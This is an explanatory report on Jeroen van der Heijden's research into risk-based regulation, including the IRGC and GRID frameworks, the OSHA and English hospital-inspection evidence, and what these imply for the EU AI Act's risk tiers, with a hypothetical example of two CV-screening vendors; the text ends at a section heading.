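# Jeroen van der Heijden on risk-based regulation and regulatory experiments, and what his work implies for AI regulation

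## Van der Heijden's research and the meaning of risk-based regulation

Jeroen van der Heijden studies regulation and urban climate policy. Two parts of his work are relevant to regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The first is his reviews of the academic literature on risk-based regulation, in which a regulator uses a transparent and systematic framework to direct its limited resources to the highest risks. The second is his studies of voluntary and experimental programmes, mostly in the building sector. The European Union's AI Act draws on both ideas. It sorts AI systems by risk and provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes in which firms develop or test AI systems for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Van der Heijden has written almost nothing about AI, so applying his findings to the Act means reasoning from green buildings and from other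 people's research on other hazards.

### Career and main studies

Van der Heijden took a master's degree in architecture in 2002 and a doctorate in public administration in 2009, both at Delft University of Technology. His architectural training probably partly explains why so many of his cases are buildings.

According to an undated profile on the news site Independent Australia, in the following years he held posts at both the Amsterdam Law School and the Regulatory Institutions Network (RegNet) of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. His main study of policy experiments, *Experimentation in policy design* (2014), comes from this period, and both universities list it among their publications. A policy experiment here is a new policy design that someone tries out in practice to learn from it, usually without random assignment or a control group. He studied 31 of them in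 Australia, the Netherlands and the United States. By April 2017 he had a joint post at RegNet and Wageningen University, according to the latter's *ENP is proud to welcome our new associate professor* (2017).

RegNet, now called the School of Regulation and Global Governance, brings together scholars of regulation from different disciplines. John Braithwaite, its best-known member, lists themes ranging from climate and energy to human rights and trade. In 1992, Braithwaite and Ian Ayres of Yale University set out the theory of responsive regulation, in which a regulator mixes persuasion with punishment and moves to more intrusive measures when a firm fails to comply. A responsive regulator thus reacts to the firm's conduct, whereas a risk-based regulator looks first at how much harm might occur.

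Van der Heijden did his work on risk in New Zealand, where he was the first Chair in Regulatory Practice at Victoria University of Wellington from 2018 to 2023. The chair was sponsored by the university, the Treasury and ten agencies from the Government Regulatory Practice Initiative, a network of the country's central and local regulators. Its advisory board asked him to review the literature on risk because, by his account, officials keen to use a risk-based approach did not always understand its foundations. He did the review between January and April 2019 and published it that June as *Risk governance and risk-based regulation* (2019).

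This research was commissioned in New Zealand for readers there, although van der Heijden remained an honorary professor at RegNet throughout and ANU's repository holds his later journal article on the same subject, *Risk as an Approach to Regulatory Governance* (2021). There is little sign that sponsorship by regulators made him less frank about a method they like. He called the shortage of comparative evaluations "shocking".

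Van der Heijden's inaugural lecture at Wellington in October 2019, *Regulatory philosophy, theory and practice*, places risk-based regulation in a long history of regulatory reform. His 2020 Wellington paper, *Responsive regulation in practice*, reviews the literature on Braithwaite's theory. *Why meta-research matters to regulation and governance scholarship* (2021), which lists him at both Wellington and ANU, uses that literature to make the case for evidence synthesis, a systematic review that selects published studies by stated rules and combines their findings. Unlike his research on buildings, for which he gathered the cases himself, his work on risk relies on other people's research, so its conclusions can be no better than the studies he reviewed.

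Van der Heijden is probably now Qiushi Professor at the School of Public Affairs of Zhejiang University in China. He is listed there by Earth System Governance, a research network whose journal he helps to edit. Its profile puts his honorary post at the Australian National University (2018–2026) among his former positions. ANU's staff page, *Prof Jeroen van der Heijden*, still describes him as an ANU professor and the Wellington chair as a previous role, but the network's profile is presumably newer because it records the end of the ANU appointment. He is currently writing a book for the publisher Edward Elgar, *Rethinking Environmental Regulation*, and the research questions he lists alongside it concern climate, ecology and cities.

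### What counts as a risk

Van der Heijden opens the 2019 review with ten conflicting definitions of risk. In 1756 the mathematician Abraham de Moivre, writing about games of chance, defined risk as the sum staked multiplied by the probability of losing it. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick generalised this in 1981 to the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences, which is still roughly what most people mean by a risk score. The International Organization for Standardization defines risk as "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", which involves no multiplication and includes good effects as well as bad ones.

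To show why the definitions differ, van der Heijden asks whether a huge boulder that may fall off a cliff poses a risk if nothing of value to humans lies below. Realists hold that the risk is a state of the world that exists whether or not anybody experiences it. Constructivists accept that the boulder is real and may fall, but say that risk exists only in human perception.

Even if everyone agrees that a village below is at risk, they can disagree about whether anyone can know the size of that risk objectively. If the probability of a fall and the resulting damage are measurable facts, a regulator could in principle map such risks and govern them perfectly. But if every estimate comes out of a social process in which people decide what to measure and which losses to count, no regulator could draw such a map, even with perfect instruments.

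People can also disagree about whose knowledge should go into the estimate. A reductionist, in the review's terms, would rely on the boulder expert's figures and a cost-benefit analysis. Someone with a systemic view would also want to hear from the people who live under the cliff, and would count effects that have no obvious price, such as the political consequences of the boulder falling.

Van der Heijden writes that the correct answers lie "somewhere in the middle", and that the same person may well think about risk differently from one situation to the next. This leaves the philosophical questions open, but his practical point still holds. Officials under pressure from their superiors or the public tend to skim over these questions, look for a tool that worked elsewhere, and apply it to their own problem. They then adopt somebody else's answers without noticing. For example, a council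 that ranked its cliffs by the probability of a fall multiplied by the cost of repairs would have decided that a boulder above an empty valley scores zero and that the villagers' fear does too, perhaps without ever discussing either.

### Risk governance and risk-based regulation

Risk governance covers all the processes by which societies identify, judge and manage risks. Risk-based regulation is narrower, and means that a regulator uses risk to sort its own work. Van der Heijden takes his definition from Julia Black and Robert Baldwin of the London School of Economics, who in 2010 described it as an evidence-based means of targeting resources and giving priority to the highest risks "in accordance with a transparent, systematic, and defensible framework".

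A government that decides how much food poisoning is tolerable, and writes hygiene rules for restaurant kitchens to match, is engaged in risk governance. If its food agency oversees 5,000 kitchens but has only enough inspectors to visit 200 this year, choosing the 200 by a published, evidence-based scoring method is risk-based regulation. Sending inspectors wherever an experienced manager suspects problems is not, even if the manager is usually right, because nobody outside the agency could check or contest the choice.

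For the same reason, van der Heijden separates risk-based regulation from the approach of Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor who advises regulators to find the biggest problem and fix it. He notes in the review that Sparrow's approach is less systematic and structured. But he did not hold to this distinction very firmly. Two years later, in *The insidious regulatory challenges of the 21st Century* (2021), a post on his blog Regulatory Frontlines, he used almost exactly Sparrow's slogan to explain the purpose of risk-based regulation.

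The meaning of the larger concept also shifts. Through most of the review he writes "risk governance and risk-based regulation" as a single phrase, and he says early on that he will move between a narrow and a broad sense of the terms. In the narrow sense, the subject is how an agency sets priorities. In the broad sense, it includes how much discretion public administration should have when facts and values are both in dispute. This is defensible in a survey of an untidy literature, but it makes the results harder to use elsewhere. A conclusion about the pair might rest on studies of inspection schedules or on very different evidence, such as studies of whether Europe is more cautious than the United States about new products.

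Risk governance is much the older of the two. The review traces it to Italian merchants of the twelfth century, who learned to estimate the uncertainty of a trading venture and sell it separately from the goods. European states began to collect systematic data on their populations during the Enlightenment, and later applied it to the new hazards of industrialisation. The courts handled these hazards badly. American tort law requires the injured person to prove the case, which is hard when a harm is indirect or takes decades to appear, so from the 1960s the federal government increasingly regulated risks to health, safety and the environment before harm occurred. European and some Asian governments followed.

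By the 1980s, governments had taken on a great deal of preventive work, and the administrations of Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher wanted it done more cheaply. The resulting movement, New Public Management, pressed government departments to become more cost-effective and efficient. Businesses already used risk assessment, as van der Heijden points out in his inaugural lecture, and regulators borrowed it. It let them spend in proportion to the risk. It also helped them answer critics, which was possibly the more important attraction. Agencies that cannot inspect everyone have to choose whom to inspect, and a risk assessment lets them "explicitly explain their selective decisions", a phrase van der Heijden quotes from the legal scholar Milda Macenaite.

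In the 2021 blog post, van der Heijden observes that risk-based allocation can leave a regulator exposed politically and reputationally when "a mathematically low risk materializes", and gives the COVID-19 pandemic as his example. Even a regulator that followed its framework correctly may have no explanation that the public will accept. In his earlier lecture, he grouped risk-based regulation with several other reforms of the past seventy years, including responsive regulation and the transfer of regulatory tasks to private bodies, and called them "patches" on the older system of commands and penalties.

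### His statements on AI

Van der Heijden mentions artificial intelligence once in his 2019 review. He lists it after information technology, nanotechnology and genetically modified food as an example of new technologies that people expect to bring huge opportunities along with risks that "cannot be (objectively) estimated". He cites three publications, dated 2009, 2013 and 2014, which he uses elsewhere in the review as examples of work on bioengineering, food safety and nanotechnology. The sentence is therefore a general remark about new technology with AI added to the list, and should not be treated as a finding about AI.

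He repeated the claim four months later in the inaugural lecture, with the same three citations, but there he said that the harms and risks of these technologies cannot "yet" be objectively estimated or foreseen. The review's wording could mean that such risks are impossible to estimate even in principle, while the lecture's wording suggests that it is too early to estimate them and that better data may come. The difference matters a great deal to a regulator, but he does not say which he believes.

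Risk-based regulation could still be useful for AI even on the stronger reading. A ranking that depends on multiplying probability by damage would be hard to defend. But van der Heijden, following the legal scholar Jenny Steele, also describes risk as a resource for making reasoned decisions when knowledge is lacking. On that view, a regulator may rank by informed judgement, provided it is open about doing so and doesn't claim that the ranking is objective.

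His two other relevant statements date from the middle of 2021. In the June blog post, he wrote that people who ask him about the biggest challenges for regulators expect him to name disruptive technology, climate change or the next pandemic. He thinks these are important but not the biggest challenges, because regulators at least know that they do not fully understand them. He worries more about problems left by earlier reforms, such as rule systems that have accumulated quick fixes and cannot be suspended for repair. The post does not mention AI and predates the release of ChatGPT by about seventeen months, so it is weak evidence of what he would say now.

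A month later he published a short review of *Algorithmic Regulation*, a 2019 collection of essays edited by Karen Yeung and Martin Lodge, and this is the closest he gets to the subject. The book is about regulators who use algorithms, and Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2021) connects this directly to risk-based regulation, because software that finds the sites most in need of attention is another way to allocate scarce inspectors. He reports Yeung's three concerns: automated decisions may fail to treat people with dignity and respect even when they cause no material harm; they may be wrong or discriminatory because of flawed data or a poor algorithm; and they may use personal data that people shared for some other purpose. He also reports the advice of Lodge and Andrea Mennicken that regulators need to understand bias, perceived fairness, explainability and reliability, and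 that outsiders should keep checking the algorithms for faults. He himself suggests that New Zealand could make algorithmic regulation part of its "regulatory stewardship", the duty of agencies to look after their rule systems over time.

All of this concerns inspectors' use of AI, whereas the AI Act is mainly about regulating AI systems themselves. Yeung's first concern applies there too, since a score built on probability and cost would miss a loss of dignity that involves no material damage. But that point is Yeung's, and van der Heijden relays it with approval.

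Very little else by van der Heijden deals with AI. Ten consecutive posts on Regulatory Frontlines, starting with a keynote lecture from February 2021, include the review of Yeung and Lodge's book but nothing on the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed that April. No study by him of the Act or of AI sandboxes was found, though his video lectures and his publications since 2023 may mention AI.

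## What the reviews found about risk-based regulation

### The searches and what they produced

For his 2019 review, van der Heijden ran six keyword searches in Web of Science, a database of academic publications. He looked for English-language work in law, political science and public administration published between 2009 and 2018. The searches returned 1,417 results, or 1,126 after he removed duplicates. He read every abstract or summary, kept the 133 publications that dealt explicitly with regulatory governance, and added 26 that those publications cited, 23 of them academic books. He then read all 159 and coded them by theme, noting which findings recurred and which were rare.

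Only 21 of the 133 publications, or 16%, examine an example of risk-based regulation in practice. Another 69 are conceptual, and 43 are about why governments turn to it. Van der Heijden refers in a footnote to 64 "empirical" articles, apparently by adding the 43 and the 21, so about two-thirds of the empirical work concerns governments' motives. Scholars based in Asia, Africa or Latin America wrote just 14 of the articles.

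Coding by recurrence identifies what scholars often say, which may not be true. If ten authors repeat a warning from the same book, it becomes a prominent theme even if nobody has tested it. Van der Heijden does not report grading the studies by the strength of their methods. He concedes that his choice of disciplines also skewed the sample. An economist who counts injuries after inspections, or a health researcher who checks a hospital regulator's risk scores, may well publish in a journal that his search did not cover.

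Van der Heijden's 2021 journal article starts from 1,125 articles and analyses 135 of them. These totals are so close to the earlier ones that the two reviews probably rest on nearly the same literature. His conclusion that "we lack a good understanding" of how the approach operates in practice therefore shouldn't count as a second, independent finding. The article does add new advice for researchers to look for a gap between what academics and policymakers say about risk-based regulation and what regulators do.

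### The four phases of the IRGC framework

The most elaborate framework in the 2019 review comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit body based in Switzerland. It has four phases. A local authority might apply them to a boulder above a village as follows.

In pre-assessment, the authority notices a possible risk and decides whether to treat it as one. A surveyor may report a new crack behind the boulder, or villagers may complain that stones keep landing on the road. Van der Heijden warns that officials may give scientific and technical signals more attention at this stage than social and political ones, in which case they would consider the surveyor's report before the villagers' complaints.

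Appraisal consists of a risk assessment and a concern assessment. For the risk assessment, an engineer estimates how likely the boulder is to fall and how much damage it would do. For the concern assessment, someone finds out what people associate with the danger, such as whether parents have stopped sending their children to the school below. Both kinds of information are usually incomplete, and the authority has no formula for combining them.

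In the characterisation and evaluation phase, the authority judges how urgently it needs to act. The literature favours a sliding scale over a simple yes or no, and van der Heijden gives the example of a traffic light that sorts risks into acceptable, tolerable and intolerable. The amber (tolerable) category gives officials a reason to keep watching a risk that is tolerable now but may get worse.

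In the management phase, the authority chooses a response and carries it out. It may consider too few options, or lack the money or the will to act on the one it prefers. Its timetable may also not match the hazard's, since councillors might face an election in three years while the boulder might not fall for fifty. Officials should keep talking to the people affected throughout the four phases.

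Van der Heijden advises regulators to use the framework as a checklist, because it doesn't tell them how to carry out any of the steps. A checklist would at least stop the authority from overlooking the villagers' fear. He includes the framework because scholars broadly regard it as good practice, but he cites no evidence that regulators who followed it prevented more harm than others.

### Black and Baldwin's GRID

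Regulators tend to concentrate on rare disasters, such as the British BSE ("mad cow disease") crisis of the 1990s or the two crashes of Boeing 737 Max aircraft. Car break-ins, tax fraud by households and dirty restaurant kitchens do less harm each time but happen constantly, and the IRGC framework does not treat them separately. Van der Heijden turns to the Good Regulatory Intervention Design (GRID) for these risks, which Black and Baldwin developed with the environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland (*When risk-based regulation aims low*, 2012).

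GRID sorts regulated parties by whether they want to comply and whether they can. A small hotel owner who would gladly follow the sewage rules but has never heard of them needs advice, while a well-staffed company that deliberately ignores the rules probably needs a threat.

Van der Heijden explains the difference between inherent and net risk with an example from driving. Seat belts deal with the risk of driving itself, and alcohol checks on New Year's Eve deal with how well drivers manage that risk. Black and Baldwin define the terms more exactly. An activity is an inherent low risk if it cannot cause intolerable harm even without controls, and a net low risk if it could cause such harm but good management currently prevents it. A chemical store with sound tanks and a competent manager might be a net low risk, but could stop being one if the manager leaves.

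They separate stable risks from those that may change or accumulate before the regulator next reviews its strategy. Combining these distinctions gives sixteen cells, and for each of them Black and Baldwin suggest how intensively to regulate:

| Regulated party | Inherent risk, stable | Net risk, stable | Inherent risk, may change or accumulate | Net risk, may change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
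| Well motivated, high capacity | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Well motivated, low capacity | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Less motivated, high capacity | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Less motivated, low capacity | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The character of the regulated firm makes much more difference here than the type of risk. A willing and capable firm gets light intervention whatever the type of risk. The distinction between inherent and net risk changes the suggested intensity only for capable but less motivated firms whose risks may change, although it can still affect which tools a regulator picks. Much therefore depends on officials judging motivation correctly, from a firm's record or their own impressions, and they have to do this with few resources because these are low-priority cases. Black and Baldwin suggest giving whole sectors a default classification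 and letting field officers depart from it if they can justify doing so.

Septic tanks show why regulators need to think carefully about small risks. The Republic of Ireland alone had more than 300,000, most of them belonging to households. A single leaking tank does little harm, but together, badly designed and badly sited tanks have polluted groundwater, lakes and rivers. A regulator that scores each site separately will rank every one as low risk, and may miss a serious problem that it would find by scoring the activity as a whole. Black and Baldwin call this choice "bundling", and it can determine the ranking before any risks are measured.

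The Scottish environment agency applied GRID to petrol stations and dry cleaners as well as to small sewage discharges, according to an undated note on the impact of research at the LSE, Black and Baldwin's own university. This shows that officials found the framework workable, but not whether it made Scottish rivers cleaner.

### Precaution and the two kinds of error

A regulator acting under uncertainty can restrict something harmless, for example by keeping a safe product off the market (a false positive), or fail to restrict something harmful (a false negative). With the same evidence, it can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

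When serious harm is rare, catching most of the dangerous firms can mean flagging many more harmless ones. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 firms are dangerous, and that a scoring system catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Inspectors would then have about 500 harmless firms on their list along with the 9 dangerous ones. Raising the threshold would shorten the list, but the system would probably then miss some of the 9.

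Van der Heijden uses the statistical labels for these errors inconsistently, so the plain terms "false positive" and "false negative" are safer. In his third chapter, a "Type I" error is a false positive, so a government that errs on that side regulates too much. In his fourth chapter, he writes that the United States leans towards Type I errors to avoid overly restrictive regulation, which only makes sense if Type I means a false negative.

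The common view that Europe is more cautious than the United States is also shaky. Van der Heijden repeats it in the fourth chapter, but in the third he says that direct comparisons across policy areas found no evidence for it. He cites the same 2012 work by the political scientist David Vogel for both statements. The comparisons probably deserve more weight, and he himself warns that contrasts between countries easily become caricatures.

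Under the precautionary principle, people should take precautions with an activity, or not carry it out at all, if it could have serious consequences and the science is uncertain. In the principle's weak form, those who want precautions must make the case for them, while in its strong form, those who want to go ahead must show that the activity does no significant harm. Critics say the principle allows intrusive rules whose costs exceed their benefits, and defenders reply that it is sensible when nobody knows how likely or how bad the harm is.

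Van der Heijden prefers to treat precaution as a matter of degree, following Jonathan Wiener and colleagues, who measure it by how early a government acts and how severely it restricts the activity. A temporary reporting duty on a poorly understood chemical would be early but mild, while a ban after decades of deaths would be late and severe. European measures range from limits on an activity to prohibition. A US statute may require an agency to show only that a risk exists, or that the risk is unacceptable even after weighing costs and benefits. A regulator that treats precaution this way can state in advance how much evidence it needs for each level of restriction, and others can then check whether it followed its own rule.

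### The reported dangers

Van der Heijden calls the risk spiral a "frequently observed" effect. When officials talk constantly about risk, the public becomes more anxious and expects more protection. The government responds with more regulation and more talk of risk, which makes people more anxious still. He cites the sociologist Anthony Giddens and a 2010 chapter by Sally Lloyd-Bostock for this. The mechanism is plausible, but he presents no measurements of public anxiety before and after a regulator changed its approach.

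The claim that risk-based regulation neglects frequent small harms is better supported, since regulators who use the method are meant to move resources away from lower risks. Black and Baldwin explain that managers at low-risk sites may become complacent when inspectors stop coming, and that the regulator may not notice because it no longer visits. The public may also care a lot about something the regulator ranks low, such as noise or smells.

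Risk scores can also create a false sense of security. Officials produce them by simplifying complex data, using proxies where data are missing and relying on historical records that may be out of date. None of this is visible in the final number, so an organisation can appear to have much more control than it does. Van der Heijden adds that a score's apparent objectivity can shift blame away from the government, and that officials who depend on outside experts for their assessments may become vulnerable to those experts' interests.

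A score can also hide who bears the harm. Van der Heijden quotes the sociologist Ulrich Beck's remark that "wealth accumulates at the top, risk at the bottom", and notes that people often suffer from risks that others impose on them. A regulator that adds up expected harm across a population could rank a hazard low even though nearly all the harm falls on one poor district.

Finally, the method costs money. In the June 2019 paper, van der Heijden writes that the promised savings may disappear if regulators do *not* take it seriously. The blog version, Regulatory Frontlines' *Risk governance and risk-based regulation(5)*, has the same sentence without the "not". The blog's wording fits his argument better, because he calls the problem a paradox and then says that proper assessments take a lot of time and resources. Doing the work thoroughly may therefore use up the savings, but a regulator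 that does it carelessly runs into the other dangers.

### More science or more democracy

Van der Heijden thinks many of these problems stem from a disagreement described by the Oxford legal scholar Elizabeth Fisher. On what she calls the rational-instrumental view, good regulation needs better data and expert analysis, or "more science". On the deliberative-constitutive view, officials need discretion and should reason with the people affected, which he summarises as "more democracy".

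He wants both but leans towards deliberation, partly because someone has to choose which harms to count and how to rank them. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, likewise call these choices "inescapably normative and political". With better data, the local authority could estimate more accurately how likely the boulder is to fall, but it would still have to decide how to compare a child's life with the cost of closing the only road. Officials and experts can handle simple, familiar risks by themselves and involve affected groups or the wider public as a risk becomes more complex or disputed.

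His other main reason is less convincing. He says that behavioural science has undermined the rational model because people's decisions are less predictable than it requires. But elsewhere in the review he stresses how badly people handle probabilities, which would affect a public meeting at least as much as a panel of engineers. He also reports no comparison in which participation led to less harm.

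### Does targeting by risk work?

The basic argument for risk-based regulation is persuasive, since deciding whom to inspect based on likely harm seems better than deciding based on habit or who complains loudest. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, argued in 2021 that attention to risk makes regulation more effective and less burdensome. It attributed the method's uneven use partly to resistance within institutions and partly to overconfidence in the alternatives.

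Stronger evidence comes from American workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly selected some workplaces for inspection. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the highest expected number of injuries.

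These gains from targeting are estimates, because OSHA did not run the improved system. They also depend on good predictions. The same researchers explain in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) that OSHA tended to pick workplaces with bad past records, which are not necessarily the most dangerous today. Research on workplace inspections in general is weaker. The systematic review *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* concluded, based on low- to very low-quality evidence, that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term.

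English healthcare is a much less encouraging case. *Accounting for failure* (Beaussier, Demeritt and colleagues, 2016) uses policy documents and interviews with 15 senior figures to explain why risk-based methods had not improved quality regulation in the National Health Service. Van der Heijden does not cite the study, although it appeared within the years he searched.

The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), was responsible for almost 50,000 providers of health and social care. It stopped regularly inspecting every provider and used statistics to decide which ones to inspect. Its first system had about 1,400 indicators and was so complicated that inspectors largely ignored it. The replacement had about 150, all with equal weight, so the share of staff with a flu vaccination counted as much as the number of "never events", such as operations on the wrong part of the body.

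The same team tested the simpler system in *Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016). They compared the risk scores of hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, with the ratings that expert inspectors later gave them in 103 inspections. Inspectors found poor performance in 39 of the 50 inspections (78%) at trusts with high-risk scores and in 43 of the 53 (81%) at trusts with low-risk scores. The scores matched the inspectors' findings 47.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

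The test assumes that the inspectors were right. But a former board-level regulator interviewed by Beaussier and colleagues called the idea of measuring quality through inspections "completely ludicrous". The scores, the ratings or both may have been wrong. Four out of five inspections also ended in a poor rating, and choosing whom to inspect first helps less when most of a sector is doing badly. Still, the CQC planned to use these scores to set priorities, and on this evidence they could not serve that purpose.

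Better statistics would probably not have been enough. A senior civil servant told the researchers that an earlier regulator had already identified the problems at Mid Staffordshire, where care had notoriously failed, but that "nobody really reacted". Beaussier and colleagues conclude that risk-based regulation needs clear goals, with trade-offs people can agree on beforehand, and reliable estimates of probability and harm. It also needs sanctions the regulator can use, which is difficult when the only one left is to close the local hospital. Politicians must also accept bad outcomes they had earlier agreed to risk. When the Somerset Levels flooded in 2014, the prime minister disowned the Environment Agency's risk-based priorities and found £20 million for local schemes that had failed the agency's cost-benefit test.

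These conditions may help explain why the American results look better. Serious injuries are fairly easy to count, whereas the British government redefined healthcare quality four times in twenty years. Beaussier and colleagues also point out that workplace safety mainly involves employers and employees, who share an interest in agreeing how much safety is worth paying for. But the conditions still need testing on other cases, because Beaussier and colleagues drew them from the failure they were trying to explain.

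Van der Heijden concluded that the evidence was too limited to say whether risk governance and risk-based regulation are desirable. That does not mean the method fails, because his review covered 21 publications on practice with hardly any comparisons and could have missed a large benefit as easily as a large harm. For the same reason, the review provides no better support for alternatives such as inspecting everyone in turn.

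## The risk tiers of the EU AI Act judged by these findings

### How the Act sorts AI

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which is close to Kaplan and Garrick's formula. But a company finds out which rules apply to its system mostly by checking whether the system's intended use is on one of the Act's lists, not by estimating either quantity.

The Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* web page. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

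The next tier is high-risk AI systems, which a provider (usually the system's developer) may sell only if it meets set requirements. Under Article 6, this tier covers two kinds of system. The first is AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if product law requires a third-party check, as with software for robot-assisted surgery. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the tier by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and it cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people.

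Some systems carry transparency duties. Providers of chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and providers of image generators must mark the output as artificial. The Commission treats these systems as a separate level of "limited risk", but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, leave this level out because legal scholars dispute that it is a distinct level. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and ranks them would fall under both the transparency duties and the high-risk rules, so the usual picture of a pyramid with separate layers is slightly misleading. All other systems are minimal risk and have no specific requirements.

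General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, have no single intended use. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act therefore regulates them by capability. Every provider must document its model, with some exceptions for open-source ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

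The dates below follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the amendments of 2026.

| Category | What puts a system in it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | One of nine listed practices | 2 February 2025 (sexual deepfakes and child abuse material: 2 December 2026) |
| General-purpose models | Capability | 2 August 2025 |
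| Transparency duties | Interaction with people, synthetic content and similar features | 2 August 2026 (marking by some generators already on sale: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk, listed uses | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, regulated products | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | No specific requirements |

The Annex III rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the product rules a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III rules by sixteen months and the product rules by twelve because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed two deadlines in 2025, and by late October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were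 due by February 2026, but the law firm Arendt records that the Commission was consulting on drafts from May to July.

### A list in the law or a choice by the regulator

Risk-based regulation, in the sense van der Heijden takes from Black and Baldwin, is a continual task for the regulator. The food agency with 5,000 kitchens and 200 inspections must decide each year where inspections will do the most good. The Act's tiers are closer to the hygiene rules that the kitchens must follow. Legislators judged in advance that some uses of AI are dangerous enough to need rules, and providers of AI for those uses must generally follow them even if their own product is fairly safe.

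Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, reports that scholars regard the tiers as largely "top-down and static" because they depend mainly on a list drawn up in advance rather than on harm measured in context. Gasiola and colleagues also trace the tiers to an abstract assessment by legislators, but still call the Act risk-based because it imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is largely about what "risk-based" means. The Act counts as risk governance in van der Heijden's broad sense of the term.

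The American workplace study and the English hospital study tested whether regulators could pick the right sites to inspect. Neither bears on whether CV-screening software belongs on a list of high-risk uses, so such research provides little evidence for or against the Act's tiers.

Lists also change more slowly than inspection plans. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only after finding that it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The EU had to amend the Act itself to ban "nudification" apps. That amendment, the Omnibus, took eight months from proposal to publication, and the ban began to apply four months later. A regulator that noticed a surge in such apps could reassign its inspectors within days, if the law already gave them a rule to enforce.

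The Act allows this kind of choice once systems are on the market. Authorities cannot examine every high-risk system, and the EU's general market-surveillance law of 2019, which also covers AI systems, requires them to choose their checks based on risk. The factors it lists include possible hazards and the firm's record of non-compliance.

National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises many of those built on the provider's own general-purpose model, and those that are part of very large online platforms. Under the European Union's amending law, the Office may open an investigation when it reasonably suspects a breach, accept binding commitments from the company, or impose fines. If a national authority asks it to act, the Office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it declines. These powers are discretionary, and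 their use counts as risk-based regulation in Black and Baldwin's sense only if the Office follows a framework that outsiders can examine.

Article 9 requires the provider to carry out another kind of continuing assessment. Throughout the system's life, the provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks to an acceptable level. This directs the company's effort, not the regulator's, and the company is the first to judge what is acceptable. If Baldwin and Black are right that such judgements are political, Article 9 leaves some political judgements to a company with a commercial interest in the result.

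### Two vendors of CV-screening software

Suppose two companies each launch a new CV-screening tool in 2028. Alder has 200 staff, tests every release for bias and publishes the results. Bramble has five staff, none of whom knows how to run such a test, and its founder thinks the Act is a nuisance. Applying GRID, Black and Baldwin's framework for lower risks, to these vendors is this report's extrapolation; neither they nor van der Heijden proposed it.

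Both tools are high-risk, since the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. According to Dhiman's summary, both companies need a risk-management system, proper control of their data, technical documentation, logs, information for the employers who use the tool, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. They must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the requirements, before anyone sells or uses it. Biometric systems are currently the only Annex III use that can need an outside assessor, so vendors of CV tools do this check themselves, and Bramble would certify its own tool even though it cannot run a bias test.

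The Act lets small firms fill in a simplified documentation form and scale their quality management to their size, although the required level of protection stays the same. This could help Bramble if it wanted to comply, but the tier does not depend on whether it wants to.

The launch date could make a bigger difference. If Bramble had lawfully sold its first copy before 2 December 2027, it could keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changed the design. This gives a founder who dislikes the Act a reason to launch early and update rarely.

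A supervisor using GRID would regulate Alder lightly whatever the type of risk. It might read Alder's entry in the EU database, answer its questions and make an occasional spot check. Bramble would need medium-intensity regulation if the risk were stable, and high-intensity regulation if it could change or accumulate. The risk from CV screening can probably do both. Vendors update their models, and if a hundred employers buy the same tool, it may turn down the same applicant a hundred times. The supervisor would therefore go to Bramble early, ask for its documentation, test the tool and set a deadline for fixing it. A fine alone would not be enough, because Bramble would still not know how to test for bias.

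GRID doesn't fit this case perfectly. Alder's tool might count as a net low risk because of its testing, but Bramble's might not be low-risk at all, which would make it one of the supervisor's main priorities. Either way, the supervisor would deal with Bramble before Alder.

Finding out which company is which would be harder, because the supervisor may have little information except database entries, complaints, incident reports and past breaches. Even the English hospital regulator could not predict inspectors' ratings, despite its many indicators. Alder's tool could also be biased despite the company's good intentions, and the supervisor would check Alder last.

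A sensible supervisor would choose some of its inspections at random, perhaps five in every thirty. This would catch a few cases like Alder's and show whether its ratings of vendors are accurate. The American workplace study was so informative because it also used random selection.

### Harms that nobody can calculate

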